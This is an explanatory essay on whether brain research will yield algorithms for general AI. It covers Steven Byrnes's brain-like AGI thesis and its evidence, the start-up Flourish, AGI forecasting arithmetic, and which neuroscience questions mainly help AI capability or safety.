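A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with the earlier ones. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory.

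The argument that only a brain-like learner would cope with unfamiliar worlds was much weaker in September 2026 than it had been in March. The scores don't show what caused the improvement. Developers who knew the format could have trained their models on similar games, but that wouldn't have required learning anything new about the brain.

The tasks are also short compared with a job or a childhood. A language model can adapt to a new game by rereading a record of its earlier moves, without changing its trained parameters. It is less clear how well this will work for a system that has to build up skill over several years.

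### What people still do better

By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as much language. Adam Marblestone said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that how brains learn so much from so little might be the most important question in science. He doesn't claim to know the answer and doubts that thinking harder will be enough to find it, so he wants neuroscientists to have much better tools.

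The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it leaves out the information children get from seeing, touching and moving. LeCun has estimated that by age four, a child's eyes have sent the brain about as many bytes as the text used to train a large language model, or more. But much of that visual information is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so rich visual experience can't be the whole explanation.

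Another possibility is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, which is far too little to set the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Zador made this argument in 2019, but he also thinks that compact genetic rules for wiring the brain give animals a large head start. Byrnes rejects the idea that evolution "pretrains" the cortex. If he is right, more of the child's advantage must come from the learning algorithm, and engineers have more to gain by finding it.

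People also keep learning on the job. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday may avoid it on Tuesday, and after a year will have picked up hundreds of habits that nobody wrote down. A language model's parameters, by contrast, are usually fixed before release. Further training can add knowledge but may also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers partly work around this by letting the model keep notes. Astra's two scores suggest that managing these notes better can help a great deal on tasks that last hours, but nobody has shown that notes can replace years of practice.

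The brain's third advantage is its low power use. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip may draw 600 or more. But the chip may use less energy on a task if it finishes sooner. A person who spends an hour writing a page uses about 20 watt-hours in the brain alone, whereas a 600-watt chip that wrote an equally good page in one minute would use 10. The brain's advantage is clearest in learning, because training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

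These comparisons show that better learning is possible, since brains do it, but not which features of the brain matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that the great variety of brain cells and the complexity of their networks could help engineers improve AI. Some of that variety may be essential to learning, while some may only keep cells fed and repaired. Engineers might also achieve the same efficiency in a different way.

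### Byrnes's case for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes expects that today's language models will not become AGI, but that a brain-like design will. He revised his series on the subject in 2026 and described the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

His argument begins with what language models can't do. He thinks people who are impressed when models answer hard exam questions confuse intelligence with book learning. His example of a harder test is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years, with no human help. He thinks today's models fall far short of this. They can do parts of the work, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. Humans developed language, science and a world economy without such outside help.

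Byrnes doesn't expect more training to close the gap because he thinks a language model's abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. The model first learns to predict human-written text, which in his view makes it good at what people have already worked out but poor at going far beyond it. He adds that language models couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained some.

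Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The learner builds a model of how the world works, uses it to predict the results of different plans, and favours the plans it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody has yet discovered the brain's version of this algorithm. Byrnes points out that a machine with the same abilities as the brain's algorithms could, by definition, do everything people can do, alone or in groups.

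That last step is sound. Human brains show that some algorithm can produce general intelligence, and a machine that reproduced the relevant parts should be able to do the same. But this leaves open how long it will take to find the algorithm, and whether developers will build AGI in some other way first. His case therefore depends mainly on his claim about the limits of imitation.

The revision keeps the main thesis of the series, including the warning that nobody knows what reward function would make a brain-like AGI care about people. Byrnes expanded his discussion of language models, although he still regards them as outside the subject. He also answered the objection that intelligence needs a body with the example of Christopher Nolan, an Irish writer who was paralysed all his life and still became an acclaimed author. If some bodily signals do matter, Byrnes thinks programmers could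 simulate a body or hormones.

Byrnes also expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or perhaps sooner, or perhaps later, and he jokes about how little confidence he has in this forecast. Counted from 2026, the main range is 2031 to 2051. The forecast is for AI well beyond human ability, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Byrnes declines to draw an exact line between AGI and lesser systems.

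### Evidence against Byrnes

The clearest evidence against Byrnes's theory would be a language model that founded and ran a successful company for years without human help. But if we waited for that, the theory would be useless as a guide, because AGI would already exist. Weaker evidence could come earlier, such as people having to step in steadily less often as projects get longer.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for this length.

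A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, which is about seven doublings. If the trend held for 28 months, models would succeed at year-long tasks half the time by the middle of 2028. The trend may not hold, and METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with clear solutions, whereas a founder must deal with customers, rivals and employees who change their minds. But Byrnes's theory implies that progress should slow well before models can run a company, so a trend that continued through 2028 would be strong evidence against it.

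Other recent evidence favours Byrnes. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This is the dependence on outside help that he describes, although one figure isn't enough to tell whether it is shrinking.

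Mathematics is one test of Byrnes's claim about going beyond human knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. If mathematicians confirm that the important results are correct and new, it will be hard to argue that such models mostly repeat what people have already worked out. Someone defending Byrnes could answer that people developed the concepts and that proofs are unusually easy to check. A model that opened up a new field and chose its own questions would be stronger evidence against his claim.

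Developers also no longer train language models by imitation alone. They add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This makes Byrnes's claim about imitation harder to test. If a language model with more reinforcement learning and a lasting memory became AGI, he could call it a step towards a brain-like design while his critics called it another success for scaling. Even on his view, neuroscience would have contributed to that design only if its inventors had drawn on findings about the brain.

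### Flourish

Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025, is a large commercial bet on the opposite view. Wired reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), and the other investors include Alphabet's venture fund GV.

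The company wants to improve AI's capabilities by solving two of the problems described above, energy use and learning after training. It pitched Bezos a system called Cortex AI with the computing ability, learning ability and energy use of a human brain, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), which quotes the pitch in Russian. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), the target is 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses.

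Thomas Reardon, one of the founders, led the team behind Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then trained as a neuroscientist and started a company that makes wristbands for controlling computers. Meta bought it in 2019. His co-founder Rob Williams is a former Amazon executive. *Our Team*, a page by Catalio Capital, one of the investors, also lists Joshua Vogelstein as a co-founder. He is a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University and helped found the Open Connectome Project. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* puts the startup's team at more than 20 specialists. They include Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind, according to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*. Wayne co-wrote the 2016 paper proposing that the brain has many training targets.

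Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory and plans to equip it with electron microscopes, which can show the fine connections between cells. One focus will be cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that some researchers regard as the cortex's repeating unit. The founders hope to find a "core algorithm" in this tissue and reproduce it on a chip, but wiring maps give only indirect evidence of a learning algorithm.

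Flourish also has a nearer-term goal, a memory system loosely based on the hippocampus that would let a model keep learning while people use it. i-SCOOP reports that the company has built a continuously learning prototype and is talking to a chipmaker about running its model on consumer devices. The memory system depends much less on new discoveries, since AI researchers have had ideas about the hippocampus to draw on for decades.

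The reported timetables vary, perhaps because they refer to different goals. SiliconANGLE reports five years for a breakthrough, while РБК-Україна reports seven to ten years for a full counterpart to the human brain. Flourish concedes that it has no results to show yet, according to bb.lv. Other researchers therefore can't check what the prototype learns, what it forgets or how much power it uses. Tech Times warns that the brain may have no single core algorithm, and that earlier brain-inspired chips never displaced conventional ones. Wealthy people think the idea is worth a gamble, but their investment isn't evidence that it works.

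### AI's help for neuroscience

David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford, has spent almost two decades in industry, at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and signed the 2022 call for brain-inspired AI. He discussed the relationship between neuroscience and AI in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. This cautious position leaves open the possibility that AGI will arrive before neuroscience provides that help.

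The host of an earlier podcast with Sussillo, Metacast's *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, was bolder. In the episode's description, he or she suggested that studying the brain may be the only way past AI's current limits, and asked whether the field is locked into transformers and the chips that run them. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this kind of problem the "hardware lottery" in 2020. A method that suits existing chips attracts money, and manufacturers then design the next chips around it. A brain-like method could be better in principle and still lose out for years because nobody makes a chip that runs it efficiently. If so, the success of transformers partly reflects the available hardware, and is weaker evidence that AI researchers have nothing more to learn from the brain.

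### Two routes to AGI

A forecaster doesn't have to decide which side is right. Suppose developers might reach AGI by a given date either by scaling up present methods or by using new ideas from the brain. Call the chance that scaling succeeds p and the chance that brain ideas succeed q. If the two routes are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

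chance of AGI = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

To use invented figures, if scaling has a 50% chance of producing AGI and brain ideas independently have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. Someone who doubts language models might put scaling at 10% too, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Forecasts depend more on neuroscience when they expect less from scaling. Brain ideas add 5 percentage points to the optimist's forecast and 9 to the sceptic's, nearly doubling it.

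The routes are not independent, however. Both need money and skilled researchers, and may need a lot of computing power. A war that cut off the supply of chips, or a law against training very capable systems, could block both. Success on one route can also help the other, since better AI helps neuroscientists to analyse recordings and trace wiring. These links make the routes more likely to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds if p and q stay the same.

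Competition for investment could instead raise the total. If language models stopped improving, investors might move their money to companies like Flourish. With the sceptic's 10% for scaling, if scaling's failure raised the chance for brain ideas from 10% to 25%, the total would be 10% + 90% × 25%, or 32.5%, compared with 19% from the simple formula.

The table shows how much the overlap alone can matter when p and q are fixed.

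| Scaling (p) | Brain ideas (q) | Most overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 20% |

A hybrid system, such as a language model with a memory copied from the hippocampus, could count as a success for either route, so a forecaster might count it twice by mistake.

Doubts about language models are therefore a poor reason, on their own, to expect AGI to be far away. Byrnes is among the strongest doubters, yet the early end of his range for AGI's arrival is only five years away. His forecast depends on a different kind of algorithm, so slower progress in language models would give him little reason to expect AGI later.

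### The brain's computing power

Neuroscience has also been used in AI forecasts to estimate how much computation intelligence requires. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He drew on estimates of the number of synapses, how often they carry signals and how much calculation each signal might involve. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, though his uncertainty covered several powers of ten.

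His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures the same year in a draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her method required no discovery about how the brain learns, because it assumed that engineers would find workable algorithms once they had enough computing power.

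One of Cotra's anchors was the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second, the total is 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times as many, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was not AGI. Cotra had given this anchor little weight, partly because evolution may have prepared the brain to learn. But if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, a person growing up gets far more general ability out of each operation than GPT-4's training did, and more computing power alone can't explain the difference.

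## Which brain research would yield learning algorithms, and which would not?

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that has to learn how to be useful and a small part that works from birth because the genome specifies its circuits. He bases his division of brain research on this anatomy, which he explains in two posts from his series on brain-like AGI, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems*. He first published both in 2022 and revised them in January 2026.

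### Learning from scratch

Byrnes says a brain region "learns from scratch" if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He also applies the term to a neural network with random weights, whose answers are no better than guesses until it is trained, and to a new flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody saves a file on it.

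Such a region can still have many innate features. The genome supplies its learning algorithm, its rules for turning stored knowledge into action, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each part learns. Similarly, engineers fixed the layout of LeCun's digit reader in advance, but it couldn't tell a 3 from an 8 until they had trained it. In a comment on *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021), Byrnes said he had stopped using the phrase "blank slate" because it gave people the wrong idea.

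Learning from scratch can even produce an instinct. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge songs but not to sing them. By trial and error, it finds the sounds that its brain rates highly. Every bird of the species might end up with much the same song, and a biologist would rightly call it innate, even though each bird had to learn it.

### The two subsystems

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He counts the hippocampus as cortex, and he assigns part of the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain best known for its role in fear, to the cortex and another part to the striatum. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes puts the total at over 90%. He put it at 96% until 2024, when he removed the pallidum and the thalamus, which passes signals to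 the cortex and also does other jobs.

The remaining 10% or less is mostly the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, such as a tax program's rule to attach a particular form if the customer lives in Texas. Nobody could deduce such rules from general principles, so a programmer has to write each one. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of swallowing. A circuit in the brainstem must activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, or food will go into the airway.

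The Steering Subsystem also needs its own senses. A dark shape that grows quickly overhead may be a hawk, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed before it did. A circuit in the mouse brainstem detects such shapes and triggers running. The genome couldn't connect this circuit to a hawk detector in the visual cortex, because the cortex develops its own categories and nobody can predict which of its cells will represent hawks. On Byrnes's account, this is why mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus, in the brainstem.

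The Steering Subsystem is named for its other main job, sending rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex. A squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to win the respect of colleagues largely because their brainstems reward different things.

Byrnes calls the "triune brain" theory rubbish, though he admits that his own account resembles it. Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s that evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one on top of a reptilian one. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both the cortex and the hypothalamus. Byrnes also doesn't separate reason from base urges, since he attributes compassion and curiosity, like hunger, to innate drives in the Steering Subsystem.

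### From anatomy to a division of research

The formula for temporal-difference learning shows where Byrnes's division of research falls:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward r, while the Learning Subsystem produces the estimates V and updates them in response to the error δ. Neuroscientists can study what δ does to the synapses and how the brain decides which of them to change. They can also study how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce r. Byrnes separates these questions in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* and cares mainly about the second.

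Research on how the learner updates is capabilities research, because a learning algorithm works for almost any goal. According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's. He infers that flexible, intelligent behaviour needs a very large Learning Subsystem. These percentages are a crude guide to intelligence, since some parrots, at 77%, come close to chimpanzees, but they suggest looking for the source of human ability in this subsystem.

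On this view, research on how the brain calculates rewards is safety-oriented because it concerns the learner's goals. An engineer who already had the cortex's learning algorithm could build something powerful without the human reward function. She could write a simple one instead, such as a point for every dollar in a bank account. She would need to know much more about human drives to make people's welfare one of the machine's goals.

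The details of the learning algorithms may matter more for making AI safe than Byrnes suggests when he calls them "minimally helpful." Suppose a boy hits his sister and his father scolds him. The boy may learn not to hit her at all, or only not to hit her when his father is watching. Which lesson he draws from the same scolding depends partly on how his brain generalizes. To predict what a brain-like AGI would learn, we would similarly need to understand its learning algorithm as well as its rewards. But that knowledge would also help anyone build the AGI, so its main effect might still be on capability.

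### Sorting research questions

| Research question | Mainly helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How do synapses in the cortex change during learning? | Capability | The answer could give engineers a general learning algorithm |
| How does a burst of dopamine lead an animal to repeat the right movement? | Capability | The reward has already arrived, and the question is how the animal learns from it |
| Which cells make an isolated mouse seek company? | Safety | The answer would help explain a social drive |
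| Why do dopamine cells respond to water when a mouse is thirsty? | Safety, indirectly | The answer would show how the brain calculates one reward |
| How do signals from the inferior olive train the cerebellum? | Capability, for control of movement | The signals correct errors in a learned skill |
| How does the amygdala link a sound with a shock? | Both | It is a learning process that ties experience to an innate reaction |

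The question of how the cortex learns is the easiest to classify. O'Reilly (2026) proposes a complete answer in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He holds that a good theory must approximate a general-purpose learning algorithm that can scale to human-level intelligence, run on known brain circuits, and explain how each mechanism works. His account is a preprint, and many earlier theories of the cortex have failed. But if his is right, a programmer could implement it in software without learning anything about what people want.

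A study described in the Allen Institute's *How the brain learns to find its next reward* examined how dopamine guides animals by trial and error towards the particular behaviour that brings a reward. An animal does many things in the seconds before a reward, and it has to learn which of them helped produce it. Engineers face the same problem when they want a robot that has succeeded at a long task to learn which of its movements helped.

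Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. The study explains very little about how a mouse learns its way back to the other mice.

Dopamine research is harder to sort because the anatomy is misleading. Most dopamine cells lie in two areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). The midbrain is part of the brainstem, so both areas belong to the Steering Subsystem, but most of the famous work on them is about learning. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports a mouse experiment in which researchers replaced drops of water with direct stimulation of dopamine-releasing fibres. The result supports the theory that dopamine signals a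 prediction error. Because the researchers supplied the signal themselves, the experiment couldn't show how a thirsty mouse's brain works out that water is good. That would require tracing the signals from thirst circuits to the dopamine cells.

The inferior olive, in the lowest part of the brainstem, is a similar case. It sends the cerebellum what many neuroscientists regard as error signals. If a rabbit hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye, the olive responds to the puff, and over many trials the cerebellum learns to close the eyelid just in time. A study of how the signal changes the cerebellum is about a learning algorithm, though perhaps not one that AGI needs, since Byrnes notes that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job. A study of how the olive detects the puff is about innate circuitry, but it wouldn't help anyone make a machine kind, so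 not every finding about the steering side is useful for safety.

Research on the amygdala belongs in both categories. A rat that hears a tone before a mild shock soon freezes at the tone alone, and this depends on amygdala synapses that change with experience. How they change is a question about learning. But these synapses also connect what the rat has learned to an innate fear response, and Byrnes thinks that similar learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, let human drives respond to ideas such as friendship. Anyone who wanted to give a machine such drives would need to know how this connection works.

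Curiosity fits the division least well. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need a curiosity drive, at least early in training, so discovering how the brain rewards novelty could give developers something they lack. If the brain also has the many specialized training signals that Marblestone discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and they explain why children learn so quickly, research on how the brain calculates them would help developers build much more capable AI. The division works better for drives that concern other people than for signals that teach an animal basic skills.

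### Evidence from the cortex and from newborns

The main argument that the cortex learns from scratch starts with how similar its areas are. Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area of the cortex does the same basic computation, and that areas differ mostly in what they are connected to. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported a test of this idea in which they had altered the brains of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, although they formed a less orderly map.

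If all areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm, Byrnes can't see how one could handle speech and another vision unless they learned to. The areas do differ. The cortex has from three to more than six layers, and a 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and his colleagues divided each half of it into 180 areas. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of one algorithm, partly because the three-layered cortex shades gradually into the six-layered kind. Two unrelated algorithms, such as one that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles, would have no useful halfway versions.

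Newborns offer a more direct test, because if the cortex is useless at first, everything useful they do must come from the Steering Subsystem. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the human cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that this control develops slowly over the first year and beyond. In the 1970s Swedish researchers removed the cortex from kittens soon after birth, and the kittens grew up able to walk, eat and groom themselves.

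But experiments on babies are easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may be excited rather than copying. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and it may have started learning in the womb, so what looks like an instinct may be learned.

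Byrnes also points to the granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, each with roughly four inputs, for a total of about 200 billion connections. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. That is about one bit for every 33 of these connections, and the genome must also specify the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is random, as it appears to be in the fruit fly's smell circuit, where genetically identical flies have different connections. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn how to respond to them.

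### Evidence from cell types

In 2023 several teams published the first detailed atlases of cell types across the whole mouse brain, which suggested that neurons are most varied outside the cortex. Neuroscientists had once expected the cortex to have the greatest variety because of its role in thinking. In 2004 Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types of neurons.

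The mouse brain atlas by Jonah Langlieb, Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and their colleagues covered more than 4 million cell nuclei. The researchers measured which genes each cell was using, and software sorted the cells into about 5,000 types with similar patterns. They then located these types in slices of brain tissue. A disproportionate share were in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, including the midbrain, although the cerebellum alone has more than half of a mouse's neurons. Kimberly Siletti and her colleagues also found a high diversity of cell types in the human brainstem.

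In their 2026 paper, Chen and Macosko compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there. They describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)^k

They argue that k is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. As a hypothetical example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.6 times as many cell types if k were 0.2, but about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. On this account, the cortex grows by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, while the brainstem adds new kinds of cell for new jobs.

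This is roughly what Byrnes's theory predicts. A general learning algorithm can run on many copies of a few parts, but hunger, vomiting and fear of heights each need their own circuits. Still, the paper is not independent support for his interpretation. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help during the writing. The paper also has not been peer reviewed. The cell counts are stronger evidence, because several teams collected them, most with no connection to Byrnes.

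### What cell counts can't show

The number of types depends on how finely researchers sort the cells. In another 2023 mouse atlas, Zizhen Yao, Hongkui Zeng and their colleagues divide the brain's cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses or 5,322 clusters. They also found that the lower parts of the brain have more cell types than the upper parts, which include the cortex, but that these types are more closely related to each other. This is somewhat at odds with Chen and Macosko's description of the hypothalamus and brainstem as collections of highly distinct cells.

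A brain region with few cell types could still have detailed innate wiring, because cells of one type can form precise connections by following chemical gradients. Fibres from the eye find their places in the superior colliculus partly in this way, and a count of cell types would miss any such wiring in the cortex.

The cell-type counts support the claim that the genome specifies more separate kinds of machinery in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. But having many cell types doesn't show that a region calculates rewards. The retina, for example, has dozens of types but doesn't produce drives. Many of the brainstem's types may serve breathing, swallowing and eye movements, and knowing about them would do little for AI safety.

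### Zador's "critique of pure learning"

Tony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than AI researchers assume. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks this limit favours general wiring rules that help animals learn quickly.

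In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then used the compressed instructions to build new ones. Before any training of their own, some of the new networks did nearly as well as fully trained ones. A short set of instructions can therefore give a large network useful skills, at least on the fairly simple tasks the researchers chose. This weakens the argument that the cortex must start out empty because the genome is small.

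Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single system. The foal's first steps could come entirely from its brainstem and spinal cord, in which case they are not evidence about the cortex. This is a good answer for the examples of newborn behaviour, and the evidence from kittens without a cortex supports it.

Evidence from inside the cortex is harder for Byrnes to answer. One commenter on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* pointed out that cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept shut. The commenter also said that connections between layers of the cortex are far from random, and asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start when edges have existed for as long as eyes have. Byrnes has suggested that the cortex could learn before birth from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina,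 which may act as artificial training images. If that counts as learning from scratch, his theory is hard to refute with evidence from newborns, because almost any early skill might come from practice before birth.

This dispute may matter less for AI than it seems. Convolutional networks easily learn to detect edges, so copying an innate edge detector from the cortex would save engineers little work. But if the cortex has an innate understanding of objects, numbers or other minds, as some psychologists believe, then copying its learning algorithm might not be enough to build AGI. Researchers would also need to find out what knowledge the cortex starts with, and that work would be capability-oriented too.

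### Plasticity in the Steering Subsystem

The hypothalamus and brainstem also change with experience. A male mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because of a change in its hypothalamus. A rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a stronger appetite for it. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight and sound aligned and can correct them if an animal wears prism glasses that shift what it sees.

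Byrnes compares these changes to the variables that record a player's health and score in a video game, which change without the game learning anything new about the world. The fight circuit in effect keeps a tally of victories, and he guesses that the superior colliculus might need only about eight adjustable numbers to align its maps, whereas the cortex has trillions of synapses. His test is whether a system would work better after training if it had many more adjustable parts. A neural network often would, but a tally of fights would not.

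This reply is enough to support the division of research, since no engineer would get a general learning algorithm from a mouse's fight counter. But Byrnes accepts that there could be a grey area between counters and learning algorithms, and neuroscientists understand only a few of the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem in detail. Some of the others may do more learning than he expects.

### How much of this do neuroscientists accept?

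Almost all neuroscientists would agree that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum do a lot of learning, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for drives and reflexes. The mouse atlases are widely used, though researchers disagree about how to define a cell type. Cortical uniformity is more controversial. Many computational neuroscientists find it a useful approximation, but hardly anyone thinks it is literally true.

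The sharp boundary is largely Byrnes's own synthesis, and so is the claim that everything on one side of it starts out useless. He says it is surprisingly hard to tell what others think of it, because most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex, and finds a similar boundary in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms. The psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject it, since they hold that evolution gave the mind many specialized abilities.

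Byrnes is quite confident in the theory, mainly because he has assumed it for years and keeps finding elegant explanations that fit it. Outsiders should give this less weight than he does, because an inventive theorist can often explain known facts with a mistaken theory. Successful predictions about experiments nobody has done yet would be more convincing.

His division of research could hold even if the boundary turned out to be blurred. If the cortex starts with many innate skills, neuroscientists could still study how it learns the rest, and they could still study why isolation feels bad to a mouse. The first kind of work would still be much more useful to someone who wanted to build a powerful AI and didn't care what goals it had.

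## How could knowledge of innate drives make AI safer, and could it also make AI more capable?

A researcher makes a mistake during a talk, notices a scientist she admires in the front row, and feels ashamed. In Byrnes's account, part of that feeling comes from the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. But these structures have no concept of a scientist, a talk or a reputation. She learned those concepts during her life, and her cortex stores them in a pattern that nobody could have predicted before she was born. So the genome can't specify a connection from the cells for "admired scientist" to the cells that produce shame.

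In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. A programmer who wanted a brain-like AGI to be kind to people would face the same difficulty, because the AGI would form its own concept of a person as it learned, and the programmer wouldn't know in advance where to find that concept.

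### Thought Assessors

Byrnes's answer is the Thought Assessor, a circuit that receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one thing the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as trigger goosebumps, fleeing or crying. According to Marblestone, Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mostly in the striatum and closely related structures. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

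Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets a playmate know that a shove isn't an attack. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other evidence that the animal is in serious trouble.

Suppose a father plays peekaboo with his baby. His face suddenly reappears from behind his hands, which is slightly alarming, but the baby is warm and hears a familiar voice. The innate circuit fires and the baby laughs. So far, the baby has not needed to learn anything about the game.

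At the same moment, the baby's cortex is responding to the father's raised hands and to the kitchen lamp. The Thought Assessor for laughter had predicted no laughter, so it adjusts its connections. A rule like the perceptron's would work, with the actual laughter minus the predicted laughter as the error.

If laughter counts as 1, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2, then after one round the weights for the hands and the lamp are both 0.2. Later that evening the lamp is on and nothing funny happens. The lamp alone predicts 0.2, so the error is −0.2 and its weight falls to 0.16. Over many evenings, the lamp's weight shrinks towards 0 while the weight for the hands climbs towards 1.

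The prediction can then set off the reaction by itself. The baby giggles when the father raises his hands, before anything sudden happens. As the child's cortex learns more abstract concepts, the Thought Assessor can link laughter to those too, and a few years later the child laughs at a story about a bear who falls into a pond.

The prediction also affects what the child wants. If the Steering Subsystem rewards play, it can also reward a thought that predicts play. The idea of peekaboo then becomes attractive, even though the innate circuit still contains nothing about peekaboo, and the child pulls the father's hands up to his face to ask for another round.

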